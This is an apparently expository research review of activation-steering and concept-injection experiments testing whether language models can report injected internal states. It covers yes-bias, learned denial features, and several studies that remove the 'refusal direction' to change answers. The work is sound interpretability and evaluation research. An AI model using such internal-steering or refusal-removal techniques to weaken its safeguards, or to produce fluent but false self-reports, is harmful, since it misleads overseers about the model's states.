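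Cross-entropy gave the clearest results. On a million tokens of web text, it rose in every model as α moved away from 0 in either direction, and leveled off at large coefficients. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell as steering toward "evil" grew stronger.

The peaks, the S-shaped curve and the U-shaped loss have been observed in real transformers but proven only for the simplified model. Prompt independence is proven for the transformer architecture itself, but only in the limit as the coefficient grows. It fits well with the leveling-off of cross-entropy, since once the output no longer depends on the prompt, more steering can't reduce that dependence further.

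### What "out of distribution" means

A common explanation for the damage from strong steering is that it pushes activations out of distribution, to values that ordinary text would almost never produce. During training, the later layers receive only activations produced by ordinary text, which occupy a small part of the space of possible activations, so training gives no assurance about what those layers will do with activations outside it. An out-of-distribution activation may have an unusual direction, an unusual length, or both.

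This idea doesn't apply to the simplified model, where one matrix decodes every activation by the same rule. There, steering makes predictions worse only by moving probability to tokens that don't suit the context. In a real model both problems can occur together, and a rise in cross-entropy doesn't show which one caused it.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate preference from utility using pairs of opposite completions, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. They defined preference as the log-odds of one completion against the other, and utility as the log-odds that the model produces either of them rather than something incoherent or irrelevant. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose almost linearly at small coefficients, then flattened. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions.

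Their explanation assumes that the activations a model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, which they call the activation manifold. It also assumes that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from that surface. Curves derived from these assumptions fit the data closely, but that doesn't establish that the surface exists. Normalization would also flatten the preference curve, because it would stop the probabilities from changing at large coefficients.

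Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, defined "out of distribution" in a way that applies to a single activation. They recorded activations for prompts on which a model showed the target behavior, reduced them to fewer dimensions and measured how far a steered activation lay from this reference set. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the reference activations vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a push of 5 units is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. An activation is out of distribution if it lies further away than 95% of the reference activations. The method then steers each token with the largest α that keeps its activation inside this boundary or, if no α does, the one that brings it closest.

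This should help keep the text fluent, but it doesn't make the content any more reliable, because models often make false statements when their activations are in-distribution. For example, if the reference prompts were ones on which the model claims to have feelings, the method would move its activations into the region typical of such claims.

### A rule for choosing the coefficient

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing α in two steps:

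1. Find the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt.
2. Below that limit, choose the coefficient at which the concept appears most often while a measure of quality stays within a budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

The authors describe this as a way to narrow the search for a good coefficient, not to replace it. They also suggest there is a "sweet spot" where the model favors target tokens before its probabilities collapse onto a few of them. In the simplified model, though, the curves have no special point that would set the strength. The target concept's probability and the cross-entropy both rise with every increase in a positive α, so the second step always selects the largest coefficient the budget allows, and the budget depends on how much damage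 the researcher will tolerate. In the three-token example, a budget of 0.12 leads to a coefficient of about 1 and "bread" in 12% of answers, while a budget of 0.71 leads to a coefficient of 2 and "bread" in 42%.

This rule is reasonable for someone who wants a more polite model and can recognize politeness in the output. For a self-report, it finds the coefficient that most often produces the desired answer in acceptable text, without checking that answer against any fact about the model. Given a vector for claiming consciousness, it would select a strength at which the model fluently claims to be conscious, or fluently denies it if the vector is reversed. The quality budget can't show which answer is true, because for small coefficients the loss of quality depends on α² and is the same whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector.

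## Small coefficients and unchanged answers

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a small coefficient, asks whether it notices anything unusual in its processing, and gets the same "no" as without steering. There are at least four possible explanations. Later layers may have weakened the perturbation before it could affect the output. The probability of "yes" may have risen too little to show in sampled text. The model may have detected the change, but a habit of denial learned in training kept the answer at "no". Or the steering vector may be irrelevant to the question. Several explanations can be true at once, and each requires a different follow-up test.

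### Perturbations that fade

Hahami and colleagues tracked an injected vector's effect past the steered layer by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream with and without the injection, layer by layer. The cosine similarity between the two versions returned toward 1 in later layers, meaning that they pointed in increasingly similar directions. The part of their difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially.

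The cosine would rise even if nothing opposed the vector, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector becomes a smaller share of it. The shrinking difference is stronger evidence that later layers canceled part of the vector, because it would stay in the residual stream at full size unless those layers added something that points against it. If each layer canceled a tenth of what remained, about 12% would be left after 20 layers.

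However, the vector can fade while its effect on the answer grows. In a related experiment, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. They read the model's answer at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation into token scores as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The correct sentence ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4, barely above the 20% expected by chance, but 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

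Hahami and colleagues also cite fading as one reason the model failed to locate or compare injections in late layers. This is less convincing, because a vector injected near the end of the network has few layers left to fade in. Their other reason, that too few layers remain to turn the perturbation into an answer, is more plausible.

A model can also be insensitive to small changes without canceling them. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps, running the rest of the model at each step. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the regions where the output hardly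 changes stable regions. For prompts with similar meanings, the output changed at a steady rate. Untrained models didn't show the jumps. The jumps became sharper with more training and, between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, with model size.

If steering starts inside a stable region, doubling a small coefficient may do nothing, while a slightly larger one changes the answer abruptly. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no such threshold, because the log-odds between two answers change in proportion to the coefficient from the start. Measuring token scores can distinguish the two cases, since in Janiak and colleagues' experiments the gap between the two competing predictions' scores also stayed flat before it jumped.

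It's unclear how far this applies to steering. Janiak and colleagues moved a single token's activation, mostly after the first layer, toward another activation that the model produces naturally. Steering usually adds a vector in the middle layers, and that vector needn't point toward any natural activation. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, the family used in the most detailed study of how models detect injections.

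### Shifts too small to appear in sampled text

In vgel's experiment on Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, steering with the "cat" vector more than tripled the probability of "yes", to 0.52%, but the sampled answer was still that there had been no injected thought. At that rate, a researcher who samples 100 answers has a 59% chance of seeing no "yes". Reliably telling the steered and unsteered rates apart would take roughly 4,000 sampled answers under each condition, while reading the next-token probabilities takes only one run with steering and one without.

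When vgel asked the model what it was thinking about and left the same vector on at the same strength while it answered, the model talked about cats. A coefficient too small to visibly change one answer can therefore still change another.

vgel then added an explanation to the prompt, which described how a transformer could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The model was now more likely than not to report the injection. The last column of this table, calculated from vgel's figures, shows how much steering multiplied the odds of "yes", meaning its probability divided by the probability of any other answer:

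| Prompt | "Yes" without steering | "Yes" with steering | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 |
| With explanation | 0.76% | 53% | about 150 |
| With explanation, wrong location of the injection | 3.3% | 22% | about 8 |
| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | about 220 |

If the explanation had only made "yes" more likely in general, steering would still have multiplied the odds by 3.5, and "yes" would have reached 2.6% instead of 53%. So the longer prompt made the answer far more sensitive to the injection.

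vgel concludes from the filler's 4.2% that the extra length can't account for the whole improvement. On the odds scale, though, the filler increased the effect of steering at least as much as the explanation did, but from a much lower starting point. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the additional steered tokens, with the explanation mainly raising the starting probability of "yes". The wording matters too, because misstating where the injection took place reduced the effect sharply in a prompt of nearly the same length. These figures are for a single vector.

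In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) expanded vgel's study to nine concepts and 24 combinations of wording and background text. With the short prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With the explanation, these figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. No other background text of similar length, including filler, helped as much with this wording of the question.

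Steering barely changed the answers to obvious factual questions, and random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect. But answers to questions that invite misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injections. The obvious questions are a weak control on their own, because when a probability is near 0% or 100%, the odds can change severalfold while the probability barely moves in percentage points.

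The explanation also doesn't help every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The false positive rate rose to 97%, so the model almost always reported an injection when there was none.

### What the middle layers contain

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Qwen's 64 layers. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42, but the probability of "yes" only began to rise around layer 48. The gap between injection and control runs was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their two larger models, where the ratio of "yes" to "no" was elevated in middle layers even when the model denied an injection.

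In vgel's readings, "yes" also rose and then dropped in the unsteered model, though less, so this pattern does not by itself show that the last layers suppress a true report. An earlier rise, in layers 46 to 52, appeared only with the long prompt and strong steering. At a quarter of the strength, only the later and less specific rise remained. The logit lens can also mislead, because it applies the final scoring step to activations that the model would normally process further.

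Another measurement shows more directly that an injection can leave a trace in the model without changing its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, asked which one they had injected, and read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62. Even without the explanation, these probabilities carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. With the same framing, the answer to the yes-or-no question had moved by only a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers accept that this establishes that the concept persists in the model's activations, but not that the model recognizes it as injected.

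### How a learned "no" can win

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how a model can register an injection but report none. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, mostly at layer 37 of 62 with a coefficient of 4. The model detected 38% of the injections on average and reported no injections on control trials.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers analyzed the MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder breaks down an MLP's computation into many features, each with a measurable activation. Two groups of features mattered for detection.

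The features that respond to the injection are called evidence carriers, and they are most common in the layers just after it. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little. Their activation grows with the steering strength, but the researchers selected them partly for that growth, so the finding is instead their effect on a second group of features, the gates.

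Gates are features in later layers that make "No" more likely than "Yes". In ordinary text, the most important one is active on words leading up to an emphatic "no". During the experiment, it was most active without steering and became less active as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction. To test whether the evidence carriers cause this drop, the researchers reset them to their unsteered values while leaving the injection in place, and the gate's activation roughly doubled.

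The researchers then tested whether the gates affect the answer by resetting them to the values they have without an injection, which restored their support for "No". The paper calls this an ablation, although it didn't switch the gates off. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, the researchers gave the gates their steered values in a run without an injected concept, and the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. So the model seems to report an injection mainly because the gates stop supporting "No".

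With a small coefficient, the evidence carriers can respond too weakly to turn off the gates, so the answer stays "no". At a coefficient of 2, Gemma detected only 10.8% of the injections. This can also happen at a coefficient of 4 for some concepts. The model never detected "monuments", for instance, because the evidence carriers reduced the gate's activation, but not by enough.

### Where the "no" comes from

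The gates seem to develop in post-training. Macar and colleagues ran the same test on Gemma's base model, which has only been pretrained. It reported detecting an injection on 42% of control trials and on 40 to 42% of injection trials at coefficients up to 4, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Its gate features also responded much less to steering. For OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, false positives fell to about zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

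The learned "no" is therefore more than an obstacle to honest reports, because a "yes" becomes informative only once the default answer is "no".

Post-training may also make the default answer too strong. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. At a coefficient of 2, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A general shift toward "yes" would have raised both by similar amounts. However, the share of injections the model both detected and named correctly rose only from 4.6% to 24.1%, so most of the additional detections did not include a correct name.

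The researchers made this comparison at a coefficient of 2 because the altered model lost coherence at higher strengths. The unaltered model performed best at 4, so removing the refusal direction also lowered the range of usable coefficients. Across five models, the average gain from removing it at a coefficient of 2 ranged from almost nothing in OLMo to 32.9 percentage points in Gemma, counting only the increase beyond false positives. Removing a random direction of matched size mostly gave no gain.

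The gates still worked after the refusal direction was removed, so the two are separate. The experiment therefore suggests that refusal training contributes to the denials, but doesn't show how. Macar and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained the five models to prefer answers that affirm some functional counterpart of inner states over answers that deny it. Detection at a coefficient of 2 improved in all five, with false positives near zero. Training them instead to prefer an emotional style sharply increased false positives.

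Even a large gain in detection doesn't make a model a better reporter in general. The researchers also trained a single vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false positives. With this vector, the model's success rate at recognizing when someone else had written an answer in its name fell from 36% to 16%.

### Vectors that are irrelevant to the question

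The same coefficient can produce a clear report for one concept and none for another. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others in 100 trials each. Longer vectors were no easier to detect, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Gemma's denials suggest that some of these vectors were more relevant than others. It denied an injection with both "silk" and "irony". It said nothing related to silk, but with "irony" it said it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke", so that vector had apparently influenced the text without changing the answer. Only "silk" seems to have had no bearing on the conversation, and even there a weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

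A vector can also be strong enough to change some answers but have little effect on the answer being studied. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built a vector from the difference between Qwen and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, a kind of training that can cause misbehavior in unrelated areas. On average, this vector raised the probability of "yes" by 2 percentage points for the question about injections and by 16.6 points for ambiguous questions, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. With one combination of wording and background text, however, it raised "yes" to the injection question by 32.9 points, so a vector that has little effect under one prompt may have a large effect under another.

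This problem is worse for questions about a model's goals or experience, because nobody knows which direction, if any, should affect the answer. A researcher might steer toward "honesty" with a vector built from true and false statements about geography, and find that the model still denies having feelings. The vector may be unrelated to how the model answers such questions.

### Interpreting a null result

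Different measurements can help separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Useful measurement | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation fades | Steered and unsteered activations in later layers | The difference shrinks and answer probabilities barely move |
| The shift is too small to sample | Next-token probabilities | The odds of "yes" change while sampled answers stay the same |
| A learned denial wins | The same test after weakening the denial, with control trials | "Yes" rises much more on injection trials than on control trials |
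| The vector is irrelevant | Other questions that the vector should affect | Those answers change and this one doesn't |

A null result only limits how large the effect of one vector can be at one strength and layer with one prompt, and that limit can be loose. A model that reports an injection 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of reporting none in 100 trials. So the 63 concepts that Gemma never detected may have true detection rates of up to about 3%.

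A model may give the same denial whether it has nothing to report or carries information that its answer leaves out. An unchanged denial therefore doesn't show either that the denial is true or that the model is hiding something.

Reading the probabilities alongside the sampled text helps narrow down why an answer hasn't changed. If the odds of "yes" are also unchanged, the perturbation probably faded, fell within a stable region or was irrelevant. If the odds have changed, the researcher can test whether a different prompt or a higher coefficient changes them further, without waiting for rare answers to appear. However, vgel and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured a single token after making the model begin with "The answer is", and a model free to choose its own opening might respond differently. A rise in "yes" also needs to be compared with results on unrelated questions, because Hahami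 and colleagues found that injections in Llama 3.1 8B raised it just as much for questions that had nothing to do with injected thoughts.

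## Intermediate coefficients and reports that can be checked

Steered models sometimes give correct answers about themselves at coefficients between those that have no visible effect and those that make the text incoherent. Concept injection lets researchers check these answers, but a model can reach a correct answer without any access to its own state.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

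1. Accuracy: the description is true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they don't have, for example.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that can't stop writing about bread may notice this after a few sentences, but so would any reader.
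4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state, such as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it. An impulse to say "love" that simply comes out as the word "love" doesn't qualify.

The injected-thought test addresses the first three criteria fairly directly, through the known concept, the control trials and the required order of the answer. The yes-or-no question gives only indirect evidence for the fourth, and Lindsey says he doesn't demonstrate metacognitive representations.

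### Claude's answers at different strengths

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers in Lindsey's experiment. A successful answer had to be coherent, affirm that the model noticed an injected thought, and name the concept or something close to it. The judge's instructions also ruled out answers of the form "Yes, I detect a [concept word]", because that wording suggests perceiving an object rather than a thought.

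The instructions are looser in one respect, because they list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept, as acceptable. That sentence could come from the same kind of impulse as "I am thinking about love". The successful answers Lindsey prints are more explicit because they all describe something unusual or injected before they name the concept.

At low strengths, Claude usually denied that there was an injected thought. It did not report some concepts even at strengths sufficient for others. In other cases the vector clearly influenced the denial. When steered toward "ocean", for example, Claude reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

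Strengths of 2 and 4 produced the most successes and were roughly tied. At strength 2 and the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 control trials, and the other production models also reported none. With 50 trials, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 11% and 33%. It is also the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and picking the best result tends to overstate the true rate. However, a later run of 50 trials with a slightly different prompt gave 18%, so the figure is probably not a fluke.

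At high strengths, the injected concept dominated Claude's answers. Steered toward "dust", Claude described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and with "poetry" it stopped addressing the question. A reader can plainly see the concept in these answers, but Claude didn't report it as an injected thought. Even stronger steering often produced garbled text.

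The layer mattered as much as the strength. Success peaked sharply for injections about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. Injections in later layers could make the model mention the concept without recognizing the injection, or recognize it too late. In one late-layer trial, Claude denied an injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. The correction was accurate and depended on the injection, but it fails the internality criterion because Claude could have inferred the injection from the odd phrase it had just written.

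The 9 detections with long random vectors suggest that the vector didn't need to stand for a recognizable concept. Concept vectors with reversed signs, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well at strength 4 as ordinary ones. The words Claude named in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that Claude made them up, although it may still have detected that something was there.

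All of these results come from a prompt that explains the procedure in advance. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 an open question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections. At the best layer and a strength of 2, which works well with the full explanation, affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection to him. One of them, with "amphitheaters" injected, described grand concert halls. The other affirmative answers, about nine in ten, gave no such sign. Some may reflect detection without identification, but this test can't distinguish that from a general drift toward "yes". Most questions about a model's experience resemble this open question more than the injected-thought prompt.

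### How steering can weaken any "no"

Claude's "yes" would mean much less if injections made "yes" more likely whatever the question. Such a yes-bias is easy to miss when researchers count answers instead of measuring probabilities. Suppose that steering adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes", which here means the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "no". Two questions with different starting points respond very differently:

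| Question | Log-odds before | "Yes" before | Log-odds after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | +1 | 73% |

Steering has done the same thing to both questions, but a researcher who samples answers will see a change only in the second.

Victor Godet reported this pattern in Mistral Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, in the blog post *Introspection or confusion?*. He steered the model with a vector for text in capital letters and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1+1=3. As he raised the coefficient, the log-odds of "yes" rose in much the same way for both questions. At a coefficient of about 6, the model claimed to detect an injected thought but still denied that 1+1=3. At other settings it accepted the false sum too.

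If a model starts closer to answering "yes" to the question about injections than to the control questions, steering over a range of intermediate coefficients will flip only its answer about injections, even if it detects nothing.

Hahami and colleagues tested for a yes-bias more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B, with 10 concepts, 8 layers and 5 coefficients. They injected a concept at the tokens of one sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. After they adjusted for its baseline preference for "no", detection accuracy reached 97.3% at layer 0 with a coefficient of 5, against the 50% expected by chance. They then made the same injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This table gives some of the average changes in the log-odds of "yes":

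| Injection layer | Question about an injected thought | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.41 | −0.40 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and coefficient, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The injections had no additional effect on the question about injected thoughts, so the 97.3% is not evidence that the model detected them. It also doesn't show that the model would have said "yes". The log-odds started at −3.96 and rose by 3.19, so on average the model still preferred "no". From layer 8 onward, the injections on average made "yes" slightly less likely for both kinds of question.

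### A uniform shift or a loss of confidence

The results in Llama fit the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which a steering vector changes the log-odds between "yes" and "no" by the same amount for every prompt. Godet argues instead that steering confuses the language model and pulls the log-odds toward zero, so a confident "no" shifts more than a hesitant one.

Questions whose correct answer is "yes" can separate the two explanations. A uniform yes-bias would make "yes" more likely, while a pull toward zero would make it less likely. The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* reports this test on 14 open models from five families. The factual questions included one about whether the Earth is round, and the question about the injection became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?".

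The results varied between models. In Qwen3 235B, answers to both kinds of question moved toward "no". In the largest Mistral model, answers to the injection question moved toward "no" while answers to the factual questions moved toward "yes", which is roughly the pattern expected if the model detected injections. Injections made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more inclined to say there had been none. The pattern was clearer when the post compared individual questions by their starting log-odds. Strong preferences in either direction tended to weaken, which favors the explanation that injections pull the log-odds toward zero.

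Such a pull would also fit with the idea that the prompt matters less under strong steering, which should make the log-odds for different questions converge. It is harder to reconcile with the nearly identical shifts Hahami and colleagues measured, unless their questions happened to start at similar log-odds.

*Introspection or entropy?* also compares the injection question with factual questions whose answer is "no". Averaged over the 14 models, the difference between their shifts was 0.013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this average combines large effects in opposite directions, so it is a poor guide to any particular model. The injection question moved further toward "yes" by 4.14 in the smallest Qwen model listed, while the factual questions moved further by 2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The post attributes much of the variation to the questions' different starting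 points, which is plausible but doesn't rule out that a few of the models detect something.

In another test from the same post, models had to say whether they detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, while a vector for another, such as masquerades, was injected. No model moved significantly further toward "yes" when the two concepts matched than when they differed. So a "yes" from these models doesn't show that they recognized the concept in the question. A model that detects only that something is unusual would also fail this test.

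### Better control questions

Lindsey's control for yes-bias used 20 unrelated questions, half factual and half about the model, such as whether it gets tired or has a special interest in fruits. Steering didn't increase Opus 4.1's rate of "yes" answers. At high strengths, its answers became too incoherent to count as "yes" or "no", but not at strength 2.

This control rules out a yes-bias large enough to visibly change the answers to all questions, but it measures answer rates, so it can miss a shift when "yes" starts out very unlikely. With no false positives in 100 control trials, Claude's starting probability of "yes" to the injection question could still have been as high as 3%. Steering would have to multiply the odds by about eight to raise that to 20%. Multiplying the odds by eight on a control question would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.1% to 0.8%, which is easy to miss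 in sampled answers. If the probability for the injection question started lower, steering would have to shift the odds more, and the shift would be easier to see in the controls.

Control questions that resemble the injection prompt are more informative, because the model is less likely to start with an extreme preference. Lederman and Mahowald used several such questions. They repeated the basic test with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. There were no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers at any layer.

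Lederman and Mahowald then changed what the prompt asked, mainly for Qwen. In one version, the model had to say whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as it did about itself, which suggests a bias toward "yes" specific to this kind of prompt. They therefore concentrated on layers and strengths at which Qwen rarely said "yes" about another model. This makes the comparison with another model less informative, because they chose the settings partly by its result, but the other questions still provide a comparison. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it claimed to feel as though it had hands (29% of the time) or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3%).

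So even at the settings most favorable to detection, a substantial share of "yes" answers may come from the form of the prompt. A general loss of confidence doesn't easily explain the rest. When Lederman and Mahowald looked at the models' intermediate layers, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no" for simple factual questions. This widened the gap between the two answers, whereas a general loss of confidence would narrow it.

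### Removing the vector before the answer

In a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, vgel objected that its experiments had left steering on while the models answered. This adds noise to the answer probabilities and allows what the post calls concept leakage, in which continued steering supplies the correct name after an uninformed "yes".

Hahami and colleagues found a large yes-bias even when they steered only one sentence of the prompt, so removing the vector doesn't eliminate the bias. Removing it does take away the most direct route to the correct name, which makes the numbered-list test that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 Coder 32B more informative. The best of their 24 combinations of wording and background text let them recover 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. With that combination, the model's probabilities favored the correct number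 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread".

A general bias toward answering "yes" can't produce this result, because the question has nine possible answers and the correct one changes with the injection. But the researchers read the model's choices from an intermediate layer, and much of the information was gone by the final layer, so the model's actual answers would reveal less.

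### Tasks that a yes-bias cannot solve

Hahami and colleagues designed two tasks for Llama 3.1 8B in which saying "yes" more often would not help. In the first, they showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which sentence it was in. They began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought in a sentence, so it only had to supply the number. For every set of sentences, they injected the same vector into each of the ten in turn, so a preference for a particular position or sentence would not raise the score above the 10% expected by chance.

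In the second task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Task | Injection layer | Coefficient | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the sentence | 2 | 5 | 88% | 10% |
| Locate the sentence | 3 | 5 | 76% | 10% |
| Locate the sentence | 4 | 8 | 65% | 10% |
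| Compare strengths | 3 | 3 against 7 | 83% | 50% |
| Compare strengths | 3 | 2 against 6 | 73% | 50% |

These are among the best results from many combinations, but they are too far above chance to be explained by selection. In both tasks, performance fell to chance for injections in later layers. Strength comparisons were more accurate for coefficients of 3 and 7 than for 3 and 5, so the model's answers reflected the size of the difference. A model that fails completely at saying whether a thought is present can therefore still have usable information about its location and strength.

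In *Introspection via localization*, Godet found a similar result with five sentences, where chance is 20%. Models with about 1 billion parameters or more performed above chance, and larger ones generally did better. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% accuracy for injections at the 18th of its 62 layers, though this was measured on only 50 predictions. Godet wrote that he had not expected this and that it had changed his mind considerably. He suggested that models may be better at detecting injections than at reporting them.

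He also reported that accuracy starts at chance, rises to a maximum as the coefficient increases, and falls again when steering becomes too strong. This is good evidence that intermediate coefficients are useful, because each prediction has a known correct answer and incoherence can only lower the score. The best coefficient still depends on the model and layer, and finding it requires knowing the correct answers.

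In one of two further tests that don't depend on a preference for "yes", Lindsey injected a concept only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked Claude either to say which word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At intermediate strengths and in a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could often name the injected concept and repeat the sentence correctly, so the injection influenced its reported thought without replacing the text it had read. All the Claude models were well above chance. Lindsey cautions that the result depends on the wording, and that removing the instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models considerably worse.

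In the other experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept into the tokens before the word, Claude more often claimed the word as its own. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the matching concept after the word. Claude's claim therefore depends on specific earlier activations, but it is still false, because Lindsey chose the word.

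### Causal bypassing

Even when an injection reliably changes a report, the report may not depend on the internal state that the injection creates. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). The injection is meant to create an internal state, which then causes the report. In causal bypassing, the injection changes the report by a separate route, and the report is correct only because the same injection produced both the state and the report.

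A steered model can easily name the right concept without detecting the steering, because the vector itself makes the concept's name more likely. Training can cause the same problem. If researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as risk-seeking, the training may have taught it the behavior and the description separately.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that the detection part of Lindsey's experiment avoided the problem. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so they saw no way for it to cause a "yes" except through the altered state. Derek Shiller then suggested another way in a comment on their post. He imagined a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient feels. The playwright has the patient say yes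 and report seeing an aardvark in order to win the bet, not because of anything the patient perceives.

A model steered toward "ocean" might likewise say "yes" because that lets it go on to mention the ocean. It would need to plan only a few words ahead, which language models can do to some extent. Morris and Plunkett acknowledged this objection in a note they added to their post.

Lindsey responded with the changed prompt that gave a success rate of 18%. It instructed Claude to describe the injected thought if it detected one, and otherwise to talk about any concept it liked. Claude could now bring up the ocean just as easily after a "no", but it reported injections about as often as before. The random vectors are also some evidence against Shiller's explanation, because they contain no concept for Claude to work into the conversation. A loss of confidence in "no" could still explain the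 nine detections with random vectors.

Another proposal from the discussion was to tell the model that the injected thoughts are about a different concept. If the model says "yes" only to get a chance to mention the injected concept, this should make it more likely to say "no". *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar mismatch test, in which injection moved the models toward "yes" about as much as when the concepts matched. A general effect of the injection therefore explains those models' answers better than a plan to mention the concept.

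The localization task limits causal bypassing in another way. The vector has no built-in association with the number 3, so the answer "3" must depend on which tokens carry the injection. Godet also found that accuracy dropped to chance when he asked which sentence the model preferred, so the injection doesn't simply mark a sentence as the answer to every question. However, a commenter on *Introspection via localization* asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract, and it picked out the steered sentence at least as well as when asked about injected thoughts. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have led the model to treat the sentence as more abstract.

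Godet takes this as further evidence that the model notices the injection. But the model may only be comparing the sentences as it has processed them and choosing the one that best fits the question. That requires sensitivity to its own activations, but so does ordinary reading. The task doesn't require the model to treat the oddity as a fact about itself, so the fourth criterion remains unmet.

### What holds up, and in which models

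| Model | Results that survive | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detecting and naming about 20% of injected concepts, against controls that count answers | Using "yes" to the open question as a sign of introspection |
| Qwen3 235B | Detection at some layers, beyond what similar absurd questions produce | Detection at the many layers where it says the same about another model |
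| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Information about several concepts after steering has stopped | A clear advantage over questions that invite misconceptions, in several prompt conditions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locating injections and comparing their strengths, in early layers | Yes-or-no detection |

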